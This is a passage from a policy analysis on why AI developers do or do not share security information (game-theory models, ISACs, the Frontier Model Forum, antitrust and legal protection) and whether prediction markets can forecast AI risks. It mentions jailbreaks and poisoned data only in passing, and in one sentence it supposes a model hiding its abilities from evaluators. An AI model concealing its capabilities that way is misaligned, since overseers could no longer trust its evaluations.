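Attack reports are usually the least risky to share, since they mostly describe others' behaviour. Incident lessons may be the most useful, but they could serve as evidence in court that the company was careless, or reveal to a rival what it is building. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cites the same fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. It also recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from legally required incident reports. If warning a rival also triggered a legal duty to report, companies would send fewer warnings.

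Leaks have damaged trust in sharing before. According to Gal-Or and Ghose's *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. NGSS claimed that CERT had given outsiders, including potential competitors, details of weaknesses that NGSS had reported to it.

Sharing can also protect the sender. Fisher (2003) describes a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share information about attacks are less attractive targets. This makes sense if an attack is expensive to develop, because a criminal earns less from it when the first victim warns everyone else. But sharing deters the criminal only if he knows that the target belongs to a sharing group.

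### A model in which nobody shares

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, extend the earlier Gordon–Loeb model of security spending to two companies. Each chooses its own spending, *x*, to minimise its total expected cost:

*P(x, θy) × L + x*

where *L* is the loss from a breach, *P* is the probability of one, *y* is the other company's spending, and *θ* is the fraction of its security knowledge that the other company passes on. Spending by either company lowers *P*, but the other company's spending helps only to the extent that it shares.

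The table uses one of the paper's curves and a loss of $100 million from a breach. A company that shares passes on three-quarters of its knowledge.

| Situation | Company's own spending | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $9m | 10% | $19m |
| Both share | $4m | 5% | $9m |
| Only its rival shares | $2.6m | 3.6% | $6.2m |
| Only the company itself shares | $9m | 10% | $19m |

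An agreement that forced both companies to share would save each $10 million and halve the chance of a breach. But if sharing is voluntary, a company does even better by withholding its own information while its rival shares. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies left to themselves will share nothing.

In the model, a company can gain by withholding security information even though sending it costs nothing. When the company stops sharing, its rival has to do more of its own security work and raises its spending from $4 million to $9 million. The company then receives three-quarters of what the rival knows, which is now more than before. This works only if the rival keeps sharing after being cut off, which a real company might refuse to do.

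Gordon and colleagues also find that enforced sharing always lowers costs but doesn't always improve security. On another of their curves, a company that receives information cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off because it saves more on security than it loses through breaches, but its users might not be if they bear much of the harm. Even with full sharing, each company spends too little because it ignores how its research benefits the other company.

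One proposed remedy is for the sharing organisation to charge each of its two members for the other's losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the average loss expected if both behave well. Each member then has a reason to prevent breaches at both companies, and the payments cancel out on average. But in one example, a company could owe nearly $100 million because its rival had been hacked. The organisation would also need to know how vulnerable each member was, which is some of the information that members are reluctant to share.

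### How helping a rival can pay

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model that includes customers. Two companies first choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, who also trust a company more when they know that its rival is giving it useful information. But information that a company shares may leak and drive away some of its own customers.

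Under these assumptions, a company can profit from making its rival's product more attractive. The rival responds by charging more, which lets the first company raise its own price without losing as many customers. Sharing a little more pays when

*b₂ × G > 2 × b₁ × D*

where *G* is the number of customers the rival gains at current prices, *D* is the number the sharing company loses through leaks, *b₁* is the number a company loses when it raises its price by $1, and *b₂* is the number it gains when its rival does so. Suppose *b₁* is 100. If the products are only moderately similar and *b₂* is 50, the rival has to gain more than four customers for each one that the sharer loses. If they are close substitutes and *b₂* is 90, it has to gain only about 2.2. Sharing is therefore more attractive when companies compete closely, the opposite of what one might expect.

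In this model, sharing and security spending also reinforce each other. When one company does more of either, the other wants to do more of both, as long as its rival's stronger security doesn't take too many of its customers. Larger companies share more because they have more sales to gain. But if sharing doesn't increase customers' trust in the rival, the companies share nothing, as in the earlier model.

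The papers disagree mainly because of what each leaves out. Gordon and colleagues hold sales fixed and count only breaches and security costs, so a company can use its rival's security work in place of its own. In Gal-Or and Ghose's later model, good security wins customers and a rival's help makes further security cheaper, so the company has a reason to keep investing. They find that this advantage weakens if security costs grow with sales and sharing reduces those costs, because the rival then spends less to serve each customer and has more reason to cut its price.

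This exception matters for AI, because a developer that runs a safety filter on every conversation pays more as its product becomes more popular. Customers also can't reward confidential exchanges they never hear about. The more hopeful model probably fits ordinary security faults, which worry business customers, better than it fits dangers to third parties. Neither model includes a race to build the next system. Gordon and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that a company profits when its rival is hacked, which would give it another reason not to share.

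### Exclusion and repeated exchange

A company is more tempted to withhold a report when it loses something by sending it. Suppose two companies can each send one report a month to the other. Each gains 5 from receiving a report and loses 2 from sending one.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

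Company A gains 2 by withholding security information, whether or not company B shares, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

A club can change this by excluding members that don't contribute. A then gets 3 if it shares and 0 if it withholds, so it shares. But a club can't always tell when a member is withholding, because a silent company may not have noticed any attacks.

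Companies that expect to exchange reports for years also have more to lose by cheating. If a company that withholds loses access for good once the others notice, sharing is worthwhile when

*w ≥ c / (c + q × (b − c))*

where *w* is the chance that the exchange will continue for another month, *b* is the value of the reports a company receives, *c* is the cost of sending its own, and *q* is the chance that the others notice when it withholds. If they always notice, *w* has to be at least 40% in this example. If they notice only 20% of the time, it has to be at least 77%.

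A bigger club can help. With six members, each report reaches five other companies, so a member receives 25 a month and still gives up 2. Even with a 20% chance of detection, *w* then needs to be only about 30%. A company that expects to win the AI race soon might put *w* lower than that and stop contributing. Some information is also too valuable to exchange. If revealing what a new model can do would lose a company an advantage worth 30, it wouldn't do so in return for reports worth 25.

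### Evidence from other industries

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) let companies in industries such as banking, energy and telecommunications exchange security warnings. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American companies to set them up, but joining and reporting were voluntary. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said they told nobody after a security incident, and less than 10% told an ISAC. Many respondents may not have belonged to one, so the survey doesn't show how much members shared. The trade publication Network Computing reported that participants in such groups typically waited for others to share first.

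Rapid membership growth doesn't prove that members share information. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, InfraGard, a sharing programme run with the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003. A review of five Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) from the same period found mixed progress.

The US government later offered an automated feed of technical warnings. Nextgov reported in June 2018 that about 190 non-federal organisations had signed up, but only six were sending information. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of warnings had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped taking part. This reliance on a few contributors looks much like the payoff table, since members received warnings for free and kept their access even if they sent nothing.

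Banks have built a more durable arrangement. Their centre, FS-ISAC, began in 1999, now has members in more than 70 countries, and charges larger institutions higher fees. Criminals often use the same methods against many banks, so members can expect a warning to be relevant to them. Regulators also expect banks to manage these risks. The fees show that members value the service, but not how many of them contribute reports. Some may pay mainly for its staff's analysis.

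The Multi-State ISAC used to provide a similar service to state and local governments with federal funding. That funding ended in September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. Fees can keep a sharing centre running, but they exclude some of the organisations that most need its warnings. Small towns with little money for security are the most likely to leave, and they may also be the easiest targets for attackers.

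### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, runs the main information-sharing arrangement between AI rivals. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Weaknesses include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

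The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety or security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may use a rival's warning to block an attack, but not to make its own model generally more capable. This should reduce the competitive disadvantage of sharing, although a company would struggle to verify that a competitor's engineers had not used the information for other purposes.

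*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had shared information about security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or dangerous uses. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

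These statements are good evidence that rivals are sharing something useful. But the Forum doesn't say how many reports members exchanged, how quickly they sent them or how many came from each company, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or one or two supply most of the reports. Publishing even anonymous totals would make free-riding easier to spot, at little risk to security.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. That averages $500,000 per member and covers work on subjects such as biosecurity and risk management as well as security sharing. The sum is small for companies of their size, so legal and competitive concerns are more likely than cost to hold back sharing.

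The Forum has some of the features that make repeated exchange work. It has only six members, so they are more likely to notice if one of them never shares anything. Longterm Wiki's summary of the Forum's entry requirements lists a minimum commitment of three years. Members' representatives make up the board, which gives each company some say over the rules but also some power to resist tougher ones.

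The Forum's small membership leaves gaps. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord but don't belong to the Forum, and neither do smaller developers or Chinese companies whose models Americans can download. An attacker who can't get past a member's safeguards may therefore be able to use another company's model. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Outsiders who received the same warnings would gain less from joining, but members would be safer if fewer companies were easy targets.

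Companies also share information to protect their revenue. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and a competitor can use it to copy some of a leading model's abilities without paying for the original research. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging ways to detect Chinese companies doing this. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that a distilled copy can lack the original's safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Stopping the practice therefore has a safety benefit, but the companies would have a strong commercial reason to cooperate even without it.

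### A government AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office. The AI-ISAC could reach AI developers as well as the power companies, hospitals and banks that use AI.

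In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described work on an AI information-sharing centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no known completion date, according to *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). A separate organisation had already held a launch webinar under the planned centre's name in October 2025. In January 2025, CISA released a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and weaknesses (CISA, 2025).

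Existing groups have questioned the need for a new centre. The technology industry's IT-ISAC published *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster. Both IT-ISAC and the organisation Meserole represents could lose influence or members to a newcomer. But a new centre would need years to build trust, and a hospital may not want to monitor a separate feed for AI attacks. A new centre would be most useful if it connected AI developers with industries they don't already warn.

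### Can anyone sell this information?

Commercial threat-intelligence companies such as CrowdStrike and Recorded Future collect information about attackers and sell it to subscribers. They have a clear incentive to keep looking, because subscribers leave if the reports aren't useful. They can follow criminal forums, study malware and watch for attacks on their clients' networks. But much of the best evidence of AI misuse is in conversations stored on AI developers' own computers. Threat-intelligence companies can't sell those records unless the developers provide them, so the developers still need a reason to share.

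Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. Bounties help a company discover faults but give it no reason to tell its rivals about them. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5 required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they couldn't pass on their findings either.

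A single company's bounty will also be too small if the same weakness affects several models. Suppose a jailbreak works on six companies' models, and each company would pay up to $30,000 to learn about it. Together they could offer a joint bounty of up to $180,000 and share the result among those who contributed. The companies would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would have some reason to understate how much the discovery was worth to it.

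### Protection from lawsuits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies legal protection, including from antitrust claims, when they share certain technical information about threats with each other or the government. They still can't use the exchange to fix prices. The act covers information such as the signs of an attack or a method of getting past a security control, so some jailbreaks may qualify. A report that an unreleased model could help design a virus probably wouldn't, because it describes a model's ability rather than an attack on a computer system.

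The Act has become unreliable because Congress has let it expire twice, despite experts' calls for a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of early December 2026, a temporary measure keeps it in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the renewal has stalled in the Senate, where the committee chairman, Rand Paul, insists on adding a provision about free speech. On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law only to 19 March 2027, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief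 reprieve* (2026).

Sharing remains legal after a lapse, but each report becomes riskier to send. In the two-company example, suppose a lapse raises the cost of a report from 2 to 4, while the value of receiving one stays at 5. Even if the companies always notice withholding, sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the exchange will continue is at least 80%, up from 40%. Short extensions cause some of the same trouble, because a company's lawyers can't promise that next spring's reports will have the same protection as today's.

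Meserole also asked for clearer guidance for companies, which want to know what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law, and whether the public could later obtain information they volunteer to the government. A promise of confidentiality would encourage candid reports, but it would also keep some evidence of danger from the public. Confidentiality is easier to justify for a newly discovered jailbreak, which criminals could use, than for a summary of an accident whose cause the company has already fixed.

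### Sharing threats is different from agreeing on pace

Antitrust law aims to prevent agreements between competitors that leave customers with higher prices or worse products. Courts are especially hostile to agreements on prices and output, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of other information exchanges. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of attackers' methods generally doesn't help companies coordinate their prices. Gal-Or and Ghose support joint decisions about security but warn that collusion on prices could undo the benefit to society.

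An agreement to slow AI development carries much more antitrust risk than sharing security information. Two developers who tell each other about a jailbreak can both fix it and keep competing. But agreeing to delay their next models by six months would directly restrict competition and make customers wait longer for better products, even though the delay might prevent a disaster.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers would need evidence beyond public statements that the companies had made a deal, since executives can reach the same view independently.

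The lawsuit came days after reports of private talks about a new safety body. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that the talks took place while the companies' leaders were publicly calling for slower development. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, which is modelled on the body that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027.

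A standards body can affect competition more than a warning service does, although talks about standards don't prove that anyone agreed to slow down. For example, the body might require a test that a large company can easily afford and a startup can't. Government oversight could reduce this danger and would make it easier to defend strict rules that had a good safety reason.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They could both be right, because some safety work already carries fairly little antitrust risk. For example, security engineers can exchange attack reports without discussing release dates. A waiver matters more if companies want to discuss limits on training or releasing new models.

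In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on such an exemption. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for routine threat reports, and it would avoid giving large companies a broad licence to cooperate. But guidance mainly covers what the agencies will do. Customers can bring antitrust cases themselves, so guidance might not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

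Reports about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to classify. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that its next model is very good at hacking. They can prepare their defences, but they also learn how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that see each other's progress find it easier to hold back without promising to. Such restraint could make everyone safer, but customers who want a better chatbot might find it suspicious. A developer could reduce this problem by sending the details to a government agency, which would tell other companies only what they needed for their defences. If the government also wanted development to slow down, it could set the limit itself, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on one.

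## Can prediction markets on technology pay for themselves and warn of danger?

A prediction market can reveal what people inside AI companies know without asking those companies to report anything. But its forecast is a public good, so most people who would benefit from a warning have no reason to pay for the market.

### How a contract works

A prediction market contract specifies an event, a deadline and the evidence that will settle whether the event happened. When a $1 contract trades at 30 cents, one trader pays 30 cents for "yes", another pays 70 cents for "no", and the exchange holds the dollar. After the deadline, the exchange resolves the contract by applying its written rules to decide what happened, then gives the dollar to the winner.

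Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a typical AI example. In November 2026, traders could bet on seven ranges for the company's value at its IPO. The market price implied a 65.5% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. But "yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents, so traders could expect to profit from correcting the price only if they thought the true chance was above 68.3% or below 62.7%. Gaps like this are normal when few people are trading.

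The winner's profit comes from the loser, and the exchange usually takes a fee, so the average trader loses money. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, remarks that joining most betting markets seems irrational. Many people still bet on elections and football for fun, and their losses reward those who do some research, but hardly anyone would bet for fun on whether an evaluator will catch a model hiding its abilities.

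### A market maker with a limited budget

Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and uses a sponsor's money to do it. An informed trader then doesn't need to find anyone who disagrees. The program follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, which *LOPMM* (2026) writes as a cost function:

*C = b × ln(sum of e^(qᵢ/b))*

Here *qᵢ* is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome *i*, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price. If all *n* outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains.

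Suppose a sponsor sets *b* at $1,000 for a yes-or-no question. Both sides start at 50 cents, and the sponsor can lose at most 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. A trader who thinks the chance of "yes" is 80% keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents. She gets 1,386 shares for $916, an average of 66 cents each. She gains $470 if the event happens and loses $916 if it doesn't. If 80% is right, her expected profit is $193, which is also the sponsor's expected cost.

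The sponsor pays for the change in the forecast, however many people trade. If one trader had moved the price from 50 to 65 cents and another from 65 to 80, together they would have paid the same $916 for the same shares. Anyone who moves the price the wrong way can expect to lose money, which helps pay the traders who correct it.

Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening the market at its own best estimate, which might be 1% for a rare disaster.

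| | Opens at 50% | Opens at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Most the sponsor can lose | $693 | $4,605 |
| Highest expected cost, if the opening price is right | $693 | $56 |
| Example of a discovery | True chance is 80% | True chance is 3% |
| Trader's expected profit from it | $193 | $13 |

In the market on the rare disaster, which looks cheap, somebody who discovers that the danger is three times as great as everyone thought can expect to earn only $13. Raising that reward to $1,000 would require a *b* of about $76,000, and the sponsor could then lose $350,000 if the disaster happened. Warnings about unlikely catastrophes are among the most valuable forecasts for AI safety, but a sponsor using this method has to risk a lot of money to get them.

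Choosing *b* is difficult even for ordinary questions. If *b* is too small, the price jumps with every trade, and if it is too large, a sensible trader with little money barely moves the price. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) studies market makers that adjust *b* as people trade, while aiming to limit the sponsor's loss.

### Who would pay?

An exchange can support itself on fees if enough people want to trade. The Anthropic valuation contract had attracted $319,365 of trading. A 1% fee would have brought in only about $3,200, even though the contract concerned the stock market debut of one of the world's most valuable companies. An exchange that earns its money from sport and elections can add AI contracts at little extra cost, but it will choose the ones people enjoy betting on. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI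 Crown in 2026* covers one such contract, on which company will lead in AI.

Exchanges can also trade with their own customers, through a trading arm, when nobody else will. Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that regulators are looking into these arms. A trading arm makes it easier to trade in a quiet market, but it profits when customers lose, and its sister company resolves the contracts.

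Companies might pay to use prediction markets as insurance. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) observes that financial markets usually exist to let people hedge risks, and that speculators come later. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. A pause would hit suppliers of chips and power, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A chip supplier might therefore pay 42 cents for a contract that pays $1 if Anthropic pauses and is worth 40 cents on average, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than it is worth on average. The extra 2 cents would reward good forecasters without any need for donations. But a supplier that stood to lose $10 million would need 10 million contracts, far more than a market the size of the Anthropic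 valuation contract could supply.

Governments have sponsored markets on technology before. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe SciCast, a market on science and technology funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. They planned for about 1,000 questions at a time and 3,000 unpaid users a month. Hanson had shown that a market on every combination of a set of events need not cost the sponsor more than separate markets on each event, though the computing can become very hard. A sponsor of markets on chip exports and on AI incidents could therefore also ask how likely an incident is if exports rise.

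Prediction markets also spare a sponsor from having to identify the experts. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* recounts Hanson's suggestion that research funders could use markets to encourage work on a question without committing money to a particular group. The reward would go to anyone who improved the forecast, including engineers the sponsor didn't know about.

### Markets inside companies

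A company that runs a market for its own staff can keep the forecast to itself, which removes the public-good problem. The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), a study of markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The published article doesn't name the third company, but an earlier version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies it as Koch Industries.

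| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Prices, the economy and politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 invited employees, of whom 57 took part |
| Rewards | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Several $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
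| Market maker | None | Hanson's rule | Hanson's rule |

The fairest test was at Ford, which already employed experts to forecast sales of its models. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each official forecast with the market price just before the forecast came out. The market's mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) was 25% lower, so its typical miss was about 13% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. The markets at Google and Koch also beat the estimates experts made when setting up the contracts, though those experts may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

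Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, though their biases shrank as they gained experience and weaker traders dropped out. Members of a project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, tended to bet on the optimistic side and didn't systematically make money. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and did better. An AI company's market might therefore get more useful warnings from staff who understand a project but don't work on it.

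Schwarz writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that accuracy didn't guarantee the markets' survival. Schwarz built Google's second internal market, on which about 15,000 employees had bet by late 2022. Managers of the company's data centre forecasts mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate, but cared more about whether a forecast was easy to explain and adjust. Schwarz had earlier tried a market on safety measures at the self-driving car company Waymo. A vice-president there agreed that it would spread information between divisions, but said that his own division aimed to restrict information.

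Google also ran a forecasting contest about large language models in 2022, and ChatGPT came out six months into it. The contest had asked about Google's own models and products, while executives needed to know what OpenAI and Microsoft would do. Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are easier to use because they don't embarrass anyone's colleagues. This is discouraging for safety, since an AI company most needs warnings about its own systems. In 2024, Anthropic announced an internal prediction market for its decision-makers.

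*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) examined whether Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending, should use prediction markets. Schwarz draws on the paper for the test that a market should cost less than its information is worth. Prizes are a small part of that cost, which also includes the work of writing and resolving questions. At Google, Schwarz did this for more than a thousand questions in 18 months while doing another job.

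### Can traders predict which research will hold up?

Markets on scientific findings are a closer match for questions about AI research. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which teams repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the results came out, researchers traded contracts that paid out if the new experiment found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The markets used Hanson's rule, stayed open for 10 to 14 days, and paid traders real money for the tokens they earned.

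Of 103 findings, 51 replicated. The markets were right 73% of the time, if a final price of at least 50% counts as a prediction of replication. A survey of the same traders was right 66% of the time. Both were too optimistic. The average market price was 63%, but only about half of the findings replicated.

The survey did nearly as well and needed no market maker. In a later project on COVID-19 research, the market did slightly worse than simpler methods. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that final prices classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 72% for the average survey answer and 76% for a formula based on the strength of the original statistical evidence. The organisers had used that formula to set the opening prices, so trading made the forecasts worse on this measure, though the difference was only a few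 claims.

Market prices and survey answers also tend to agree. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the correlation between them across 41 experiments was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A sponsor that only wants expert opinion can probably just survey the experts. A market is more useful when new information keeps arriving, or when someone the sponsor wouldn't have surveyed knows the answer.

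### AI contracts and their record

Traders on public exchanges can bet on when AI companies will release products, which company will lead, and what those companies will be worth. Some contracts also bear on safety, such as the one on Anthropic pausing its training. A single month's outcome can't show whether its price of 40% was accurate, because an event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time. A fair test needs many contracts, to check whether about 40% of the events priced at 40 cents took place.

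Election markets have a long record of this kind. Hanson cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small American exchange, beat major opinion polls 451 times out of 591. But elections have regular dates, official results and decades of polling behind them. AI contracts have a much shorter history, and a good record on release dates wouldn't show that traders can predict a dangerous ability. A company chooses its release dates and hundreds of employees may know them, but perhaps nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it.

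The best-known forecasting contests on AI have had mixed results. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned paid forecasters to predict AI progress. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but the actual figure was about 50%. This shows that people with money at stake can badly underestimate AI progress, although these forecasters weren't trading in a public market.

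### Insiders at AI companies

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Four Polymarket accounts that had bet on a release by 13 December made over $13,000 between them, according to Rocket Drew in The Information. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes a larger case, in which 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser within 40 hours of the announcement. The data company Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious 77 bets that 60 accounts made on OpenAI events. These patterns suggest inside knowledge but don't prove it.

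OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the company's rule against using such information for personal gain. In May, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over bets that allegedly made more than $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) says the account risked about $2.75 million. The bets concerned the most searched people on Google, not AI releases.

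Insiders make prices more accurate, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". But the public gains very little from learning the launch date of a browser 40 hours early. Outside AI, too, *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a spike in bets on the war an hour before the American strikes began, too late for most people to respond. An insider has little reason to bet early, because waiting until the event is certain reduces the risk and ties up money for less time.

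Insiders also take the reward meant for outside research. In the $1,000 market, an employee who knows the answer can take nearly all of the $693, leaving almost nothing for someone who spent a week studying the question. Outsiders who expect this will stop trading, and the price will then carry little information until the last few hours.

Rivals and enemies can read the prices too. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classified 556 as potential insiders. It also identified 152 suspicious accounts in military markets. It warns that if speculators can spot insider bets and act on them immediately, armed forces and intelligence agencies can do the same. An AI company faces a similar risk, since competitors can learn from bets on an unannounced model when to expect it.

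### What US law allows

In 2010, Google lobbied the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, because it wanted to open its first internal market to the public. Schwarz says the effort failed as political support for deregulation faded after the financial crisis. Kalshi won the CFTC's approval in 2020. Prosecutors and the CFTC now treat Spagnuolo's bets as swaps, a kind of financial contract covered by federal commodities law, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. If the courts agree, employees who bet on their company's secrets risk criminal charges as well as dismissal.

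Both large exchanges now emphasise enforcement. Kalshi has banned users for insider trading. Its chief executive argues that open trading records help to expose the practice (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Google case gives this some support, because online users publicly guessed that the account belonged to an insider before the authorities acted. Polymarket says it helped the prosecutors (Axios, 2026, *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*). State governments and federal regulators are still fighting over who controls these markets.

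This legal trend weakens the case for using public markets to reveal what happens inside AI companies. The proposal to subsidise such markets in the forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* depends on insiders contributing what they know. An employee who has seen a dangerous test result would now be safer reporting it under whistleblower protections in a state such as Illinois than betting on it. Federal law also lets the CFTC block contracts on terrorism, war or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Contracts on AI-assisted attacks could easily fall into that category.

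### Winnings that nobody can spend

A contract on human extinction is useless as a forecast because no winner would be alive to collect. Less extreme catastrophes cause a milder form of the same problem. Let *p* be the chance of the event, and let *v* be the value to a trader of a dollar after the event, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. The most the trader would pay for a "yes" contract is

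*price = p × v / (p × v + 1 − p)*

If the true chance is 20%, the price falls quickly as money loses its value:

| Value of $1 after the event | Highest price for "yes" |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 20 cents |
| $0.50 | 11 cents |
| $0.10 | 2.4 cents |
| $0 | 0 cents |

Low prices on catastrophe contracts are therefore poor evidence that AI is safe. A price of 2 cents could mean that traders think a disaster is very unlikely, or that they think it is fairly likely and would ruin the currency, the exchange or themselves. According to the forum post, traders may also expect someone to confiscate their winnings.

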